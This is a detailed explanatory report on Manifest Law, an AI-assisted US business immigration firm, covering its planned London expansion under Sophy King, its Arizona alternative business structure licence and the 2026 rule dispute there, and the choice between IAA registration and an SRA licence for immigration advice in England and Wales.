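# Manifest Law in London: how an AI-native US immigration firm works and plans to expand

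## The London announcement and the company behind it

Manifest Law is an American law firm that practises business immigration, helping employers and their staff obtain and keep visas and work permits. The firm runs on software made by Manifest OS, a venture-backed New York company that also provides the central staff who handle intake, billing and case preparation. On 3 November 2026, Manifest Law (2026) announced that it had appointed Sophy King, who has spent more than twenty years in corporate immigration services, as president of international immigration. King is the company's first hire in the United Kingdom, and a London office is to follow.

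Manifest Law calls itself "AI-native", meaning that it was built around AI software from the start, rather than adding AI tools to an existing way of working. According to Manifest OS's April 2026 funding announcement, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with several steps) help to gather the documents for a visa case, fill in the forms and draft the supporting text. Lawyers then review the drafts and sign them off. Manifest Law says the aim is to remove busywork while keeping the lawyer in place.

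Pricing is also part of Manifest Law's design. The firm mostly charges a fixed fee agreed in advance, so it benefits when software shortens a case, whereas a firm that bills for its lawyers' time by the hour earns less.

The firm's clients range from startup founders to large technology companies. Its typical work includes employment-based green cards and two temporary visas, the H-1B for skilled workers and the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability. It does not take asylum or deportation defense cases.

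### What the company announced

A day after the announcement, Rose (2026) described the plan in *AI-native US firm opening in London as part of global expansion*, an article for Legal Futures, a British news site that covers the legal market. King's job is to take the business into more than 100 jurisdictions and open 40 offices over the next year. The one-year deadline applies to the offices, but Rose's wording leaves it unclear whether it also applies to the jurisdictions. Either way, with only 40 new offices planned, Manifest would apparently serve most of these jurisdictions without a local office.

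Dan Mishin, the founder and chief executive of Manifest OS, told Rose that the work abroad would combine local counsel (lawyers or advisers qualified in the country where the client needs a permit), a central global team and a single software system. Mishin said the plan came from clients' complaints about their existing law firms. The clients said that quality differed from country to country and that nobody could give them one report covering all their cases.

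In the UK, King intends to employ lawyers and other immigration professionals. In the US, by contrast, lawyers first built their own practices under the Manifest name, using its software and back office, and the firm only later began to hire lawyers as well. King wants a small team in every country the company enters, because she thinks a firm that uses AI properly needs fewer people. She also wants the teams to plan ahead for employers. For example, she described an adviser who tells a client that it will need 20 work permits next year and already has a way to get them faster or more cheaply, whereas the usual adviser waits for the client to ask.

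The plan for London has changed since the spring. In April 2026, Legal Futures' *AI-powered US firm targets UK after $60m fund-raise* reported Mishin as saying that the company was working on an application to become an alternative business structure (ABS) in England and Wales and would open there that year. An ABS is a licensed law firm that non-lawyers may partly or wholly own. By November, King saw no current need for that licence and expected the UK operation to come under the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) instead. The IAA registers immigration advisers who are not regulated as solicitors, barristers or other lawyers.

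The appointment is the only part of the announcement that has already happened. The London office, the UK team and the other offices are still plans, as is a move into another area of law in 2027. Mishin confirmed that move to Rose but would not name the area. Baker and Ochsner (2026), writing for Bloomberg after the April funding round, gave tax law as an example of where the company might expand. Mishin also told Rose that revenue had grown tenfold during 2026, but did not give the underlying figures.

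There is no sign yet that the London office has opened. On 30 November 2026, Manifest Law's website listed offices only in Phoenix and New York City. This is weak evidence, because the page also left out King almost four weeks after her appointment, so the company may not have updated it.

### Sophy King

King has spent her career in immigration consultancy and the software that consultants use, and is not a qualified lawyer. She started at Emigra as an assistant immigration consultant and rose to director for consulting and compliance, managing teams across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She then ran knowledge management at Pro-Link Global, another immigration consultancy.

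King founded Peregrine Immigration Management in 2011, according to Envoy Global (2022), which described the business when it hired her. Peregrine provided immigration information and case management online. In 2015 it was bought by CIBT/Newland Chase, an immigration services group where King served as senior vice president of global immigration. She was responsible for unifying the group's immigration practices across 26 countries and for its outside partners and immigration software, according to Envoy Global's company biography, *Sophy King*.

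After Newland Chase, King set up her own consultancy, Owl Immigration. In January 2022 she joined Envoy Global, a Chicago company that sells immigration services and software to employers, as interim president of global immigration, and later became president. Envoy Global's *Leadership Team* page, which carries company news from as late as May 2026, no longer lists her.

Rose says King led Newland Chase and Envoy Global, but King's titles suggest a slightly narrower role. She ran global immigration at each company, and at Envoy she joined a team under a separate chief executive. Her Newland Chase job is the closest in her record to the new one because it involved getting offices in many countries to work the same way, though the new job covers about four times as many countries.

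Envoy's structure also resembles Manifest's. In 2022 it was a technology company affiliated with two separate law firms, which did the legal work for its clients, so King has experience of a business in which one company owns the software and another practises law. She told Rose that she was drawn to Manifest by how fast Mishin wanted to grow, a pace she had once thought possible "before everybody told me it wasn't".

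### Dan Mishin and the two companies

Mishin came to legal services from property. Founder Lodge's *Manifest OS*, a profile of the company, lists two earlier businesses: Bear Hostels, which ran hostels in the former Soviet region, and June Homes, a rental company that raised more than $70m from investors including SoftBank. Mishin was chief executive of June Homes until it was acquired in 2025, when he became chairman.

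In Built In's *June Homes Emerges From Stealth With $50M as Real Estate Goes Global*, Mishin pitched June Homes by arguing that an outdated rental process served both landlords and tenants poorly. He now pitches Manifest with a similar argument about lawyers and their clients, and mainly blames the billable hour.

Mishin also has a personal reason. He is Ukrainian and went through the American immigration system, from an O-1 visa to citizenship. According to Manifest OS's fundraising announcement in April, he paid tens of thousands of dollars in fees and dealt with opaque timelines, poor communication and avoidable errors. The company was also using the story as marketing.

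Manifest OS and Manifest Law are separate companies, although news reports often treat them as one. Manifest OS makes the software and has chosen not to sell it to existing law firms. It owns no hourly-billing practice to protect. It recruits and trains paralegals, administrators and legal writers, handles billing and marketing, and sets the standards for the shared brand. Investors put $60m into Manifest OS in April 2026. Manifest Law has the clients and gives them legal advice. Legal Futures compared the arrangement to Keystone Law, a British firm whose lawyers run their own practices on a shared platform.

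Several legal entities trade under the brand "Manifest Law". Manifest Law names three of them: Manifest Legal Services LLC, Manifest Legal Solutions LLC and Manifest Law PLLC. It states that they do not necessarily form a single partnership or answer for one another's acts. Only the first is identified as an ABS, licensed by Arizona, so Rose simplifies by calling Manifest Law as a whole an Arizona ABS. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025) defines an ABS as a business that provides legal services and includes non-lawyers with an economic interest or decision-making authority in the firm.

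It is unclear whether King works for Manifest Law or Manifest OS. According to the headline of the 3 November announcement, Manifest Law named her as president, but Rose places her at Manifest OS. The difference matters because Manifest Law is a law firm and Manifest OS is a supplier to it.

On 1 July 2026 Manifest Law (2026) announced that Jeff Joseph, then president of the American Immigration Lawyers Association, would join the law firm to lead its US immigration strategy, the domestic counterpart to her post. Joseph came from Berry, Appleman & Leiden, a business immigration firm where Manifest Law's head of legal operations, Haesung Kim, had also been a partner. The managing attorney, Avi Goldenberg, previously worked at large law firms and as general counsel to technology companies.

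In April, Manifest OS claimed more than 100 immigration lawyers and over 3,000 client engagements. The lawyer count includes co-counsel, outside lawyers who share responsibility for a client's case with the firm. The firm's website names twelve lawyers, but the list may be incomplete.

### When the firm began

Rose wrote that the company had set up its law firm "earlier this year", meaning 2026, but that date is too late. In April 2026 Manifest OS described itself as eighteen months into the work, which puts the start at about October 2024, and Legal Futures had repeated the eighteen-month figure at the time. Arizona records show that the licensed entity already existed in November 2025, and the company has published approval rates for cases that the immigration authorities decided in the third quarter of 2025. Chambers and Partners' *Manifest Law* (2025), an entry in a guide that ranks lawyers,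 includes one immigration lawyer at the firm, in Massachusetts, which is independent evidence that the firm existed before 2026. Rose may have been thinking of the funding round, which did take place in early 2026.

The firm's founding year is less certain. CodeX TechIndex's *Manifest Law*, in Stanford University's index of legal technology companies, and Martindale's *Manifest Law*, in an American directory of lawyers, both give 2023. Each is weak evidence on its own, because the Stanford entry marks the firm as inactive and the Martindale entry describes a Manhattan practice with a firm size of five that handled employment law and family visas as well as work permits.

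Still, the two agree on the year, and a small practice of that kind would be consistent with the other evidence. Most likely, a conventional firm opened under the Manifest name in 2023, and Manifest OS counts its eighteen months from the platform's later launch. Mishin was still running June Homes on both dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Manifest Law is founded, according to two directories |
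| About October 2024 | The eighteen months of operation that Manifest OS cited in April 2026 begin |
| 2025 | Mishin moves from chief executive to chairman of June Homes after its acquisition |
| By November 2025 | The Arizona-licensed entity exists |
| April 2026 | Manifest OS announces its $60m funding round; Mishin plans to seek an ABS licence in England and Wales and open there within the year |
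| 1 July 2026 | Manifest Law announces that Jeff Joseph will lead US immigration strategy |
| 3 November 2026 | Manifest Law announces King's appointment |
| 4 November 2026 | Legal Futures reports the plans for London, 40 offices and more than 100 jurisdictions |
| 30 November 2026 | The firm's website lists offices in Phoenix and New York City only |
| 2027 (planned) | The company enters a second area of law; the year set for opening 40 offices ends in November |

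## How an Arizona licence lets investors own the firm

In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm. Professional conduct rule 5.4 bars nonlawyers from sharing in legal fees or holding an economic interest in a firm, according to LawNext's *Arizona Is First State to Eliminate Ban on Nonlawyer Ownership* (2020). The rule is meant to protect lawyers' judgment, because an outside owner who wants a return might press them to take too many cases or settle too early. To raise money, partners can put in their own savings or borrow from a bank, but they cannot sell a stake to a venture capital fund.

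The Arizona Supreme Court (2020), which regulates the state's lawyers, dropped its ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms from 1 January 2021 and replaced it with a licence for firms with outside owners. According to Legal Futures' *Arizona to drop rule banning non-lawyer ownership of law firms*, the court borrowed the term "alternative business structure" from England and Wales, and Arizona became the first state to allow such firms permanently. Utah had approved a two-year trial shortly before, but kept its ban for firms outside the trial.

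An ABS licence changes who may own a firm without changing who may practise law. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the business itself may not practise, and only individuals authorised to practise law in Arizona may provide its legal services.

### The licence step by step

Section 7-209 of the Arizona Code of Judicial Administration (ACJA) governs the licence. The court has amended the section several times since Manifest applied in 2024.

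To apply, a firm files forms with the Arizona Supreme Court's licensing staff for the business and for each "authorised person", meaning anyone who can make decisions for the firm or whose economic interest in it reaches a set share. That share was 10% when Manifest applied. In October 2025 Marquita Brazil, the manager of the ABS programme, proposed raising it to 25% in *7-209 Alternative Business Structures* (2025). The court approved the change in an order of 22 December, *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2025), although the State Bar's page still gives the old figure. The applicant must also show that its licence would serve at least one approved purpose, such as wider access to legal services, innovation or investment capital.

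Staff then check the application, following steps that the Arizona Supreme Court revised in a March 2025 order. They can take fingerprints from authorised persons for a criminal records check, review their credit and ask the applicant to supply anything missing. The applicant normally has 90 days to complete everything. If the investigation takes staff more than 80 hours, the applicant pays $100 for each extra hour.

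Staff send a written recommendation to the Committee on Alternative Business Structures, which considers it at a public meeting. The committee must satisfy itself that the firm's lawyers will act independently, that client information will stay confidential and that the owners' policies will not interfere with lawyers' duties. It then makes its own recommendation, and the Supreme Court decides. If the committee recommends refusal, the applicant can ask for a hearing with a disciplinary judge before the Supreme Court decides.

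Every ABS must have a compliance lawyer, an active member of the State Bar who has decision-making authority in the firm and supervises it. Since December 2025, one person may do this job for no more than three firms. The compliance lawyer must report substantial breaches of the rules to the State Bar, audit the firm's policies and procedures twice a year, and keep a written report of each audit.

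The auditor is part of the firm's own management, which limits the audits' independence. Court staff can demand the reports, but they may choose to inspect only some firms each year. Every two years, the firm applies to renew its licence and the committee questions it in public.

### Manifest's licence and its investors

The Alternative Business Structures Committee voted seven to none, with one member recused, to recommend Manifest Legal Services LLC for a licence on 12 November 2024 (*Meeting Minutes*, 2024). It recommended all six new applicants that day, though two of the others drew three votes against. The committee made twice-yearly audits a condition for all six.

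Mishin has also said the licence was approved in November 2024, which is close to the start date of about October 2024 implied by Manifest OS's account. If the first licence ran for two years, it would be due for renewal in about November 2026.

Mishin runs both the licensed law firm and its supplier, though the two companies may be legally separate. In March 2026 he signed a letter as chief executive of Manifest Legal Services LLC. It was one of several letters that the Arizona Judicial Council received alongside Bell's *ACJA Forum Comment* (2026). Arizona permits the same person to run both companies as long as the lawyers make the legal decisions.

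In November 2025 the committee approved investment funds of two venture investors, First Round Capital and Quiet Capital, as additional authorised persons. Once a firm has its licence, the committee can approve new authorised persons without a Supreme Court decision. The threshold was still 10% then, so the funds presumably either held at least 10% of the economic interest in the firm or had some power over its decisions.

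A similar investor might not be vetted today, because under the December 2025 rules a fund with a 15% stake and no decision-making authority is not an authorised person. The rules also count only direct interests, so a fund that owns shares in a parent company, rather than in the ABS itself, may not be covered.

The definition of an economic interest also covers suppliers of management services or software if their payment depends on the law firm's revenue or profits. Manifest OS supplies both. If it takes a percentage of Manifest Legal Services' revenue, it has an economic interest in the firm even if it owns no shares, but a flat fee would not give it one. Manifest OS did not disclose in its funding announcement how the law firm pays it.

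### Working in other states

Immigration law is federal, and federal rules let a lawyer admitted in any state represent clients before the immigration agencies. An Arizona lawyer can prepare a visa petition for an employer in Texas, for example. But lawyers admitted elsewhere remain subject to their own state's rules on ownership and fee sharing, so Manifest cannot simply bring all of them into a firm with outside owners.

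One way round this is co-counsel, where a lawyer with a practice outside Arizona and the ABS take on a client together and both work on the case. Arizona allows the ABS to pass its earnings to investors, and the other lawyer's practice needs no outside owners. Manifest OS has confirmed that lawyers who use its platform sometimes share cases with Manifest Legal Services LLC.

The risk is that the outside lawyer's home state may treat the two firms' division of the fee as sharing fees with the ABS's non-lawyer owners, which rule 5.4 forbids. For this reason, *So You Want to Start an Arizona Alternative Business Structure*, by the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq, advises prospective owners to keep track of other states' rules.

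Investors can instead own a management services company that supplies a lawyer-owned firm with staff, software, marketing and billing. They profit from what the company charges the firm, so the firm does not need an ABS licence. Under rule 5.4, the charges must be a genuine price for services rather than a disguised share of legal fees, and lawyers must keep control of the cases.

Manifest OS's back office does the work of a management services company, so it could support lawyer-owned firms as well as the ABS. The company has not explained who owns the brand's other two entities, Manifest Legal Solutions LLC and Manifest Law PLLC. Many states reserve the PLLC (professional limited liability company) for licensed professionals, so lawyers may own Manifest Law PLLC. The PLLC form is only weak evidence of this, because Arizona also grants ABS licences to PLLCs.

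The engagement agreement matters more to the client than the brand because it names the lawyers and the entity that owe the client professional duties. The bar in each lawyer's state can discipline that lawyer. Manifest OS is not the client's law firm, and it says that only licensed lawyers set legal strategy, make case decisions and give advice.

The entities behind Manifest Law are not necessarily liable for one another's mistakes, so a client of one cannot count on compensation from another. A client whose case has co-counsel can hold both sets of lawyers accountable. The ABS must tell the State Bar each year whether it has professional liability insurance, and the State Bar must publish the answer, so clients can check.

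### The 2026 dispute over Arizona clients

Arizona's programme has attracted many firms whose clients live outside the state. Many ABSs handle personal injury claims or mass torts, in which large numbers of people sue over the same product or event. These firms gather cases and refer them to other lawyers around the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona May Crack Down on Referral Law Firms*.

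*ACJA 7-209* (Brazil, 2026), published in January 2026, proposed requiring that each licence benefit people or entities in Arizona and that every ABS actually provide legal services. The draft that went to the Arizona Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, required this benefit only "at least in part".

The State Bar objected that this was too weak. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Bar Wants Tighter Restrictions on Investor-Fueled Firms* (2026) reported that the Bar feared investor-backed firms would use Arizona solely to launch business in other states. It wanted firms to serve mainly Arizona consumers, and wanted applicants to have to prove the benefit. It also argued that ABSs carried risks that traditional firms did not, and that policing nationwide firms would strain its disciplinary office.

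The State Bar had reason to see the draft as a retreat. According to its guidance, a 2025 court order already requires licences to benefit people or entities in Arizona, without the qualifier "at least in part".

Taylor Bell, an Arizona lawyer who sits on the ABS committee but wrote in a personal capacity, defended the draft. Bell argued that the State Bar regulates lawyers wherever their clients live, and that traditional Arizona firms may serve the whole country. Bell also thought Arizona, with about 7.6 million people, was too small a market to repay investment in new legal services.

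Bell accepted that a nominal link to Arizona should not be enough, and suggested ways to show a real one. A firm might have an office in the state, use Arizona lawyers as its main providers, earn revenue from Arizona work or do free work for residents. This was a useful compromise because the phrase "at least in part" does not specify how much Arizona work a firm needs.

ABS owners argued similarly about scale. Rasa Legal clears criminal records for $250, and its chief executive, Noella Sudbury, wrote that this price depended on having clients both inside and outside Arizona. Patrick Forrest of JusticeDirect, which helps with small claims and landlord disputes, reported that fear of new rules was already making investors cautious. Richard Nearhood, whose firm practises tax law, warned that businesses with tax problems in several states might not count as "Arizona consumers".

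Mishin argued that legal technology is expensive to build and affordable only if a firm spreads the cost over many clients. Mishin also wrote that innovative firms would go elsewhere if Arizona imposed the State Bar's standard. The argument about costs is plausible for a firm that has invested heavily in software. The threat to leave is less convincing, because most states still ban outside owners. The most likely alternative would be a management services company attached to lawyer-owned firms.

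Mishin also claimed that Manifest had expanded access to legal services for Arizona consumers, but did not say how many of them it had served. By contrast, a subsidiary of LegalZoom, an online legal services company, reported that it had helped more than 1,500 Arizona residents with trademark filings. Without a comparable figure from Manifest, it is hard to judge how much Arizona gains from licensing the firm.

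The owners described the State Bar's request differently. Forrest opposed a rule that would limit ABSs to Arizona clients, which would be much stricter than requiring them to serve mainly Arizonans. Mishin objected to requiring an Arizona benefit "without qualification", which might still allow many clients elsewhere. Some of the predicted damage therefore depended on the strictest reading of the proposal.

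The owners largely won. The council approved the changes on 12 March 2026, and the chief justice signed the Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026) six days later. Under the new text, a licence must "at least in part" further the programme's objectives for people in Arizona. The firm's lawyers must also provide at least some legal services, so a business that only makes referrals no longer qualifies. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) described the changes as placing some restrictions on out-of-state work.

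The text sets no minimum share of Arizona clients and includes none of Bell's suggested tests. It does make a concession to the State Bar by requiring the committee to find that an applicant has "demonstrated" that it meets the objectives.

Manifest should be able to meet the new standard fairly easily. Its lawyers work on visa cases themselves, and it has an office in Phoenix. The ACJA defines a "person" to include companies, so helping an Arizona employer hire from abroad can count. But committee members can still disagree about what is enough. In June 2026 they split over another applicant, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of DMX Partners, LLC* (2026). A majority recommended a licence, while the dissenters doubted that the firm would improve access to legal services.

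### What the complaint figures can show

Both sides in the dispute claimed to be protecting clients. Bell's main evidence was a June 2025 study by David Freeman Engstrom, Natalie Knowlton and Lucy Ricca of Stanford Law School, *Legal Innovation After Reform*. They found that Arizona had 19 authorised ABSs in 2022 and 136 in April 2025. Only two ABSs and their compliance lawyers had faced formal discipline, and those cases concerned procedure and oversight rather than systematic harm to consumers. Bell added that ABSs drew markedly fewer complaints per lawyer than traditional firms, but gave no rates.

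In February 2026, the Arizona Republic found that 10% of licensees had been accused of mishandling cases, misleading clients or defrauding consumers, and that state regulators had done little in response, according to The Washington Times (2026). By comparison, the two disciplined firms in the Stanford study were about 1.5% of the 136 then licensed.

Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. The Stanford researchers relied mainly on formal complaints, while the journalists interviewed clients and examined court records and business practices. An accusation does not prove misconduct, so 10% may overstate the problem. Counts of formal discipline probably understate it, since many unhappy clients never file a complaint and cases can take years to decide. Most of the firms were also new, so problems with some of their work would not yet have appeared.

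Bell treated disciplinary action as a sign that oversight works. That may be true of the cases regulators catch, but a low number of cases could result from either good conduct or weak enforcement.

Neither investigation reveals much about Manifest. Many ABSs earn their money from injury claims, where firms are tempted to collect large numbers of clients and pass them on. A fixed-fee immigration firm benefits when a case takes less time, so it might instead be tempted to skimp on the evidence or the lawyer's review. Complaint totals for the whole programme cannot show whether Manifest avoids this.

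### Utah, California and Illinois

Utah has gone further than Arizona in restricting firms like Manifest. In September 2024 it tightened the rules of its trial and began rejecting for-profit businesses that offer only immigration services, as Forrest pointed out to the Arizona council. It also began weighing a firm's impact in Utah against its reach elsewhere, which disadvantages companies built to serve the whole country. Manifest Law is a for-profit firm that practises only immigration law, so it could not currently join the trial.

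The number of authorised businesses in Utah fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in April 2025. Mishin and Bell both blamed the stricter rules. They are probably partly right, but some firms could work in Arizona instead. Rocket Lawyer, an online legal services company, obtained an Arizona licence a few months before it withdrew from Utah. The fall therefore reflects Arizona's appeal as well as Utah's restrictions, and does not show how many firms would give up if Arizona adopted similar rules.

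A California law signed in October 2025 bars the state's lawyers from sharing fees with out-of-state alternative business structures (ABSs), with narrow exceptions. It applies to contracts made from 1 January 2026 and runs until 2030. The law mainly stops California lawyers from splitting contingency fees, which depend on winning the case, with ABSs.

Manifest has to be careful when it works with co-counsel in California, even though the state's restrictions on fee sharing are not obviously aimed at fixed-fee visa work. If a California lawyer divides a client's fee with Manifest Legal Services, the arrangement may need to fit one of the exceptions to those restrictions. An Arizona lawyer who handles a federal visa case for a California employer without California co-counsel does not raise the same problem, because no California lawyer shares the fee.

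By June 2026 Illinois had passed legislation to tighten oversight of management services companies, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *PE's Law Firm Roll-Up Strategy Faces New Guardrails, But Not Roadblocks* (2026). Deal advisers told the magazine they expected carefully structured investments to continue.

The legislation could affect Manifest if Manifest OS supports lawyer-owned firms in Illinois. Charging clients a fixed fee would not resolve the concern, which is about the law firm's relationship with its supplier. Manifest OS's role extends from client intake to quality checks, and the more of a firm's daily work a supplier controls, the harder it is to show that the lawyers are in charge.

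## Who may give immigration advice in London

In England and Wales, people who are not lawyers may give most kinds of legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only a few activities for authorised lawyers, such as conducting court cases and preparing certain property and probate documents. Immigration advice is not one of them, but non-lawyers must still register before giving it, according to Legal Futures' *New powers for regulator to crack down on immigration advisers*.

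This unusual rule comes from section 84 of the *Immigration and Asylum Act 1999*, which allows only a "qualified person" to provide immigration advice or services. Anyone else who does so in the course of business commits a criminal offence, even if they make no profit. According to a UK Parliament document on the 2025 reforms, the regulator's purpose is to protect vulnerable people from illegal advice and poor service. The ban applies equally to advisers whose clients are large employers.

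The ban covers both immigration advice and immigration services, according to the Immigration Advice Authority's *How to become a regulated immigration adviser*. Immigration advice is advice about a particular person's immigration matter, such as a visa, citizenship or deportation. Immigration services means representing that person before a court or tribunal, or in correspondence with the government. A consultant who tells an engineer which work visa to apply for therefore needs to be qualified, but someone who publishes a general guide to work visas does not.

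The definition of immigration advice mainly covers entering, staying in or leaving the UK. Manifest's London staff could therefore probably advise on American or German work permits without registering with the IAA, although other countries may have their own rules. An organisation that only advises other advice services does not need to register either. Manifest's lawyers abroad could help the London team with a difficult case, as long as the London team advised the client.

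A person can qualify to give immigration advice by registering with the IAA, by belonging to a legal profession with its own regulator (such as solicitors, barristers or chartered legal executives), or by working under a qualified person's supervision. An unregistered business cannot comply by paying a solicitor to check its work, because the solicitor's regulator must regulate that work. Manifest could not, for example, have unregistered London staff prepare visa cases with its software and then send them to an outside solicitor for approval.

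### Registering with the IAA

An organisation that applies to the IAA must name its advisers, its owners and the people who run it. The IAA assesses whether they are fit for the role by looking at their honesty, finances and record of obeying the law, and at whether they are likely to follow its rules. It also assesses competence, which means that advisers must know enough for the work they want to do and the organisation must have suitable resources, management and procedures.

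IAA registration doesn't require a law degree or any other particular qualification. Sophy King could therefore run an IAA-registered firm without being a lawyer. She would probably have to complete part of the application as a manager, but would need to pass the IAA's test only if she advised clients herself.

Advisers register at one of the three levels listed on Legal Choices, a consumer information website. Level 1 (advice and assistance) covers basic applications within the Immigration Rules, the Home Office's conditions for entering and staying in the country. Level 2 (casework) adds more complex cases, including applications outside the Rules, and Level 3 (advocacy and representation) adds appeals.

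The Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) extended Level 1 to cover administrative review on 5 October 2026, according to the update history of its *IAA adviser registration explained* (2026). An administrative review is a request by an applicant for the Home Office to check a refusal for mistakes.

Level 3 advisers can represent clients in immigration tribunals, but registration does not entitle them to conduct litigation in the higher courts. Under the Immigration Advice Authority's *Application for Judicial Review Case Management* (2017), they can apply for separate permission to manage a judicial review, a challenge to the lawfulness of a government decision. A solicitor or barrister must still do the reserved court work.

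The IAA is also changing its tests. In September 2026 it paused them while it replaced its test provider, and expected them to resume from November, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Immigration Advice Authority introduces significant changes to competence assessment process*. Under the new system, people who want to found an advice firm must pass before the firm applies for registration, whereas previously they took the test after applying.

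Candidates for the new test must pass a technical part, which lasts from two and a quarter to three hours depending on the level, and a 45-minute part on ethics and professional standards. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Immigration Advice Authority publishes new guidance to support revised competence assessments* reported on 1 December that candidates who pass have three months to get onto an organisation's application. If they miss that deadline, they must wait six months before taking another test. They can take up to three tests at the same level in a year.

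The pause could delay Manifest if its first London advisers have not already passed the test. Later hiring may be easier, because the IAA's September 2025 guidance lets a registered firm take on an adviser from another registered firm without a new test if the adviser moves within six months and keeps the same level and type of work.

Registration normally lasts a year, and the firm pays a fee each time it renews. The fee depends on the level of work and, at Levels 2 and 3, on the number of advisers. The IAA publishes a register of the organisations and advisers it has authorised, so an employer can check whether Manifest's London business has registered and what work it may do.

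### Obtaining an ABS licence from the SRA

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licenses alternative business structures (ABSs) in England and Wales under the Legal Services Act 2007. A non-lawyer needs the SRA's approval to hold 10% or more of an ABS. The SRA must be satisfied that the investor is fit and proper and will not undermine the lawyers' professional duties.

The 10% test also covers stakes in a parent company. Arizona's threshold is now higher and applies only to direct stakes, so the SRA might examine some Manifest investors that Arizona would not.

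At least one of the firm's managers must be an authorised lawyer. The firm also needs a head of legal practice, who must be a lawyer and makes sure the firm complies with its licence, and a head of finance and administration, who is responsible for how it handles money. It must keep clients' money separate from its own and carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims for negligence. Its lawyers can then conduct litigation and any other reserved activities that the licence covers.

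The two routes also differ in staffing. In an ABS, neither the solicitors nor the advisers they supervise need to register with the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA), according to its *IAA regulation and solicitors*. One solicitor could therefore supervise several paralegals who have never taken the IAA's test. In a commercial IAA firm, each paralegal would need IAA authorisation before advising clients, unless the IAA had agreed to let them work as a supervised trainee.

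Solicitors who join a commercial IAA firm can keep their practising certificates, but they must also pass the IAA's test and can do only the work that their IAA level allows. If the two regulators' codes of conduct conflict, they must follow the IAA's.

| | IAA-registered commercial firm | ABS licensed by the SRA |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | The whole UK | England and Wales |
| Outside owners | Allowed, if the IAA considers them fit | Allowed, with SRA approval for non-lawyers who hold 10% or more |
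| Who runs the firm | Managers need not be lawyers | At least one manager and the head of legal practice must be lawyers |
| Who may advise | Advisers authorised at the right level, and approved trainees | Solicitors and the staff they supervise |
| Court work | Tribunal appeals at Level 3 | Tribunal appeals and litigation in the higher courts |
| Yearly fee | Depends on the level of work and, at Levels 2 and 3, the number of advisers | Depends mainly on the firm's turnover |
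| Complaints | To the IAA | To the Legal Ombudsman about service and to the SRA about misconduct |

The IAA's fees could suit King's plan for small teams, because a fee based on headcount would benefit a firm with few advisers and high revenue.

### Why Manifest changed its plan

In April 2026 Dan Mishin told Legal Futures that the company had chosen England and Wales for its first expansion abroad because American clients wanted help with immigration to other countries and the jurisdiction already had an established ABS system. By November King expected to take the IAA route instead. The only reason King gave Rose was that the UK business did not yet need an ABS licence.

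King did not explain the change further, but the most likely reason is that Manifest does not need an ABS licence in London. It needed one in Arizona so that investors could own part of a law firm, but the same investors can own an IAA-registered firm in London as long as the IAA considers the owners fit.

Timing may also have mattered, because Mishin wanted to open in 2026. The Legal Services Act gives the regulator six months to decide on an ABS application, which it can extend to nine. If Manifest had applied in the summer, the decision might not have come until 2027. The IAA route may not have been much quicker for a firm that needed new advisers to pass the test, because of the pause that began in September.

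The IAA route covers most of the work a business immigration firm does. Manifest could apply for sponsor licences and work visas, ask the Home Office to review refusals and, with Level 3 advisers, handle appeals. It would have to send clients elsewhere for litigation in the higher courts, or at least bring in an outside solicitor or barrister. Employers rarely need such litigation for routine work visas, but it matters when the Home Office threatens to take away a sponsor licence, because judicial review is usually the only way to challenge that decision in court.

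The company's move into a second area of law in 2027 could change which form of regulation suits it. IAA registration covers only immigration, but Manifest would not automatically need an ABS licence for another area, because most legal advice is not a reserved activity. Tax advice, for example, is not reserved, but a business would need authorisation to handle property sales or probate. Manifest might still want an ABS licence to attract solicitors who do not want to give up part of their role, or clients who prefer an SRA-regulated firm.

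### A sponsor licence and five visas

Suppose a London software company wants to hire five engineers from abroad. It first needs a sponsor licence, the Home Office's permission to employ workers on sponsored visas. Each engineer then needs a Skilled Worker visa, the main route for people with a job offer from a licensed employer.

| Step | The employer | An IAA-registered firm | An ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
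| Apply for the sponsor licence | Can apply for itself | Level 1 adviser or above | Solicitor or supervised staff |
| Confirm each job offer to the Home Office | Responsible as the sponsor | Can help at Level 1 or above | Can help |
| Prepare five straightforward visa applications | Can advise the engineers free of charge once it has a licence | Level 1 adviser or above | Solicitor or supervised staff |
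| Handle an application that falls outside the Immigration Rules | Limited to free help on the sponsored route | Level 2 adviser or above | Solicitor or supervised staff |
| Ask the Home Office to review a refusal | Should send the engineer to a qualified adviser | Level 1 adviser or above | Solicitor or supervised staff |
| Challenge a decision by judicial review | Needs a lawyer if the company wants to be represented | Level 3 adviser with extra permission can manage the case, but not conduct the litigation | Authorised lawyer |

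The licence application does not fit neatly within the 1999 Act's definition of immigration advice, because it concerns a company rather than a particular individual. But the Immigration Advice Authority lets Level 1 advisers handle both sponsor licences and work visas, so Manifest could use them for an entire straightforward case.

The employer could also do much of the work itself. A licensed sponsor does not need IAA registration to advise the workers it sponsors, or their immediate families, about their applications on the sponsored route. The help must be free, and the exemption does not cover consultants the employer pays. It should cover the software company's HR manager using Manifest's software to help an engineer apply, but Manifest's own staff need to be qualified to advise the engineer.

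Employers can therefore handle simple cases without an outside adviser, particularly if software makes the forms easier. Manifest would have to persuade them that its advice is worth the fee. King's proposal to plan employers' permits a year ahead is one way to do this, since employers that recruit only occasionally are less likely to have the expertise in-house.

If one of the five engineers once overstayed a British visa, a Level 1 adviser may need to pass the case to a Level 2 colleague, depending on how complicated it is. An office with only Level 1 advisers would then have to refer the engineer to another firm, so Manifest will probably want a few advisers above Level 1 from the start.

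### Protection for clients and the IAA's new powers

The choice of regulator affects the engineers more than their employer. An ABS's clients can complain about poor service to the Legal Ombudsman, and the SRA runs a compensation fund that can repay money a dishonest lawyer has taken. Both mainly serve individuals and small businesses. A large employer would usually have to claim against the firm's insurance or go to court, whoever regulated the firm.

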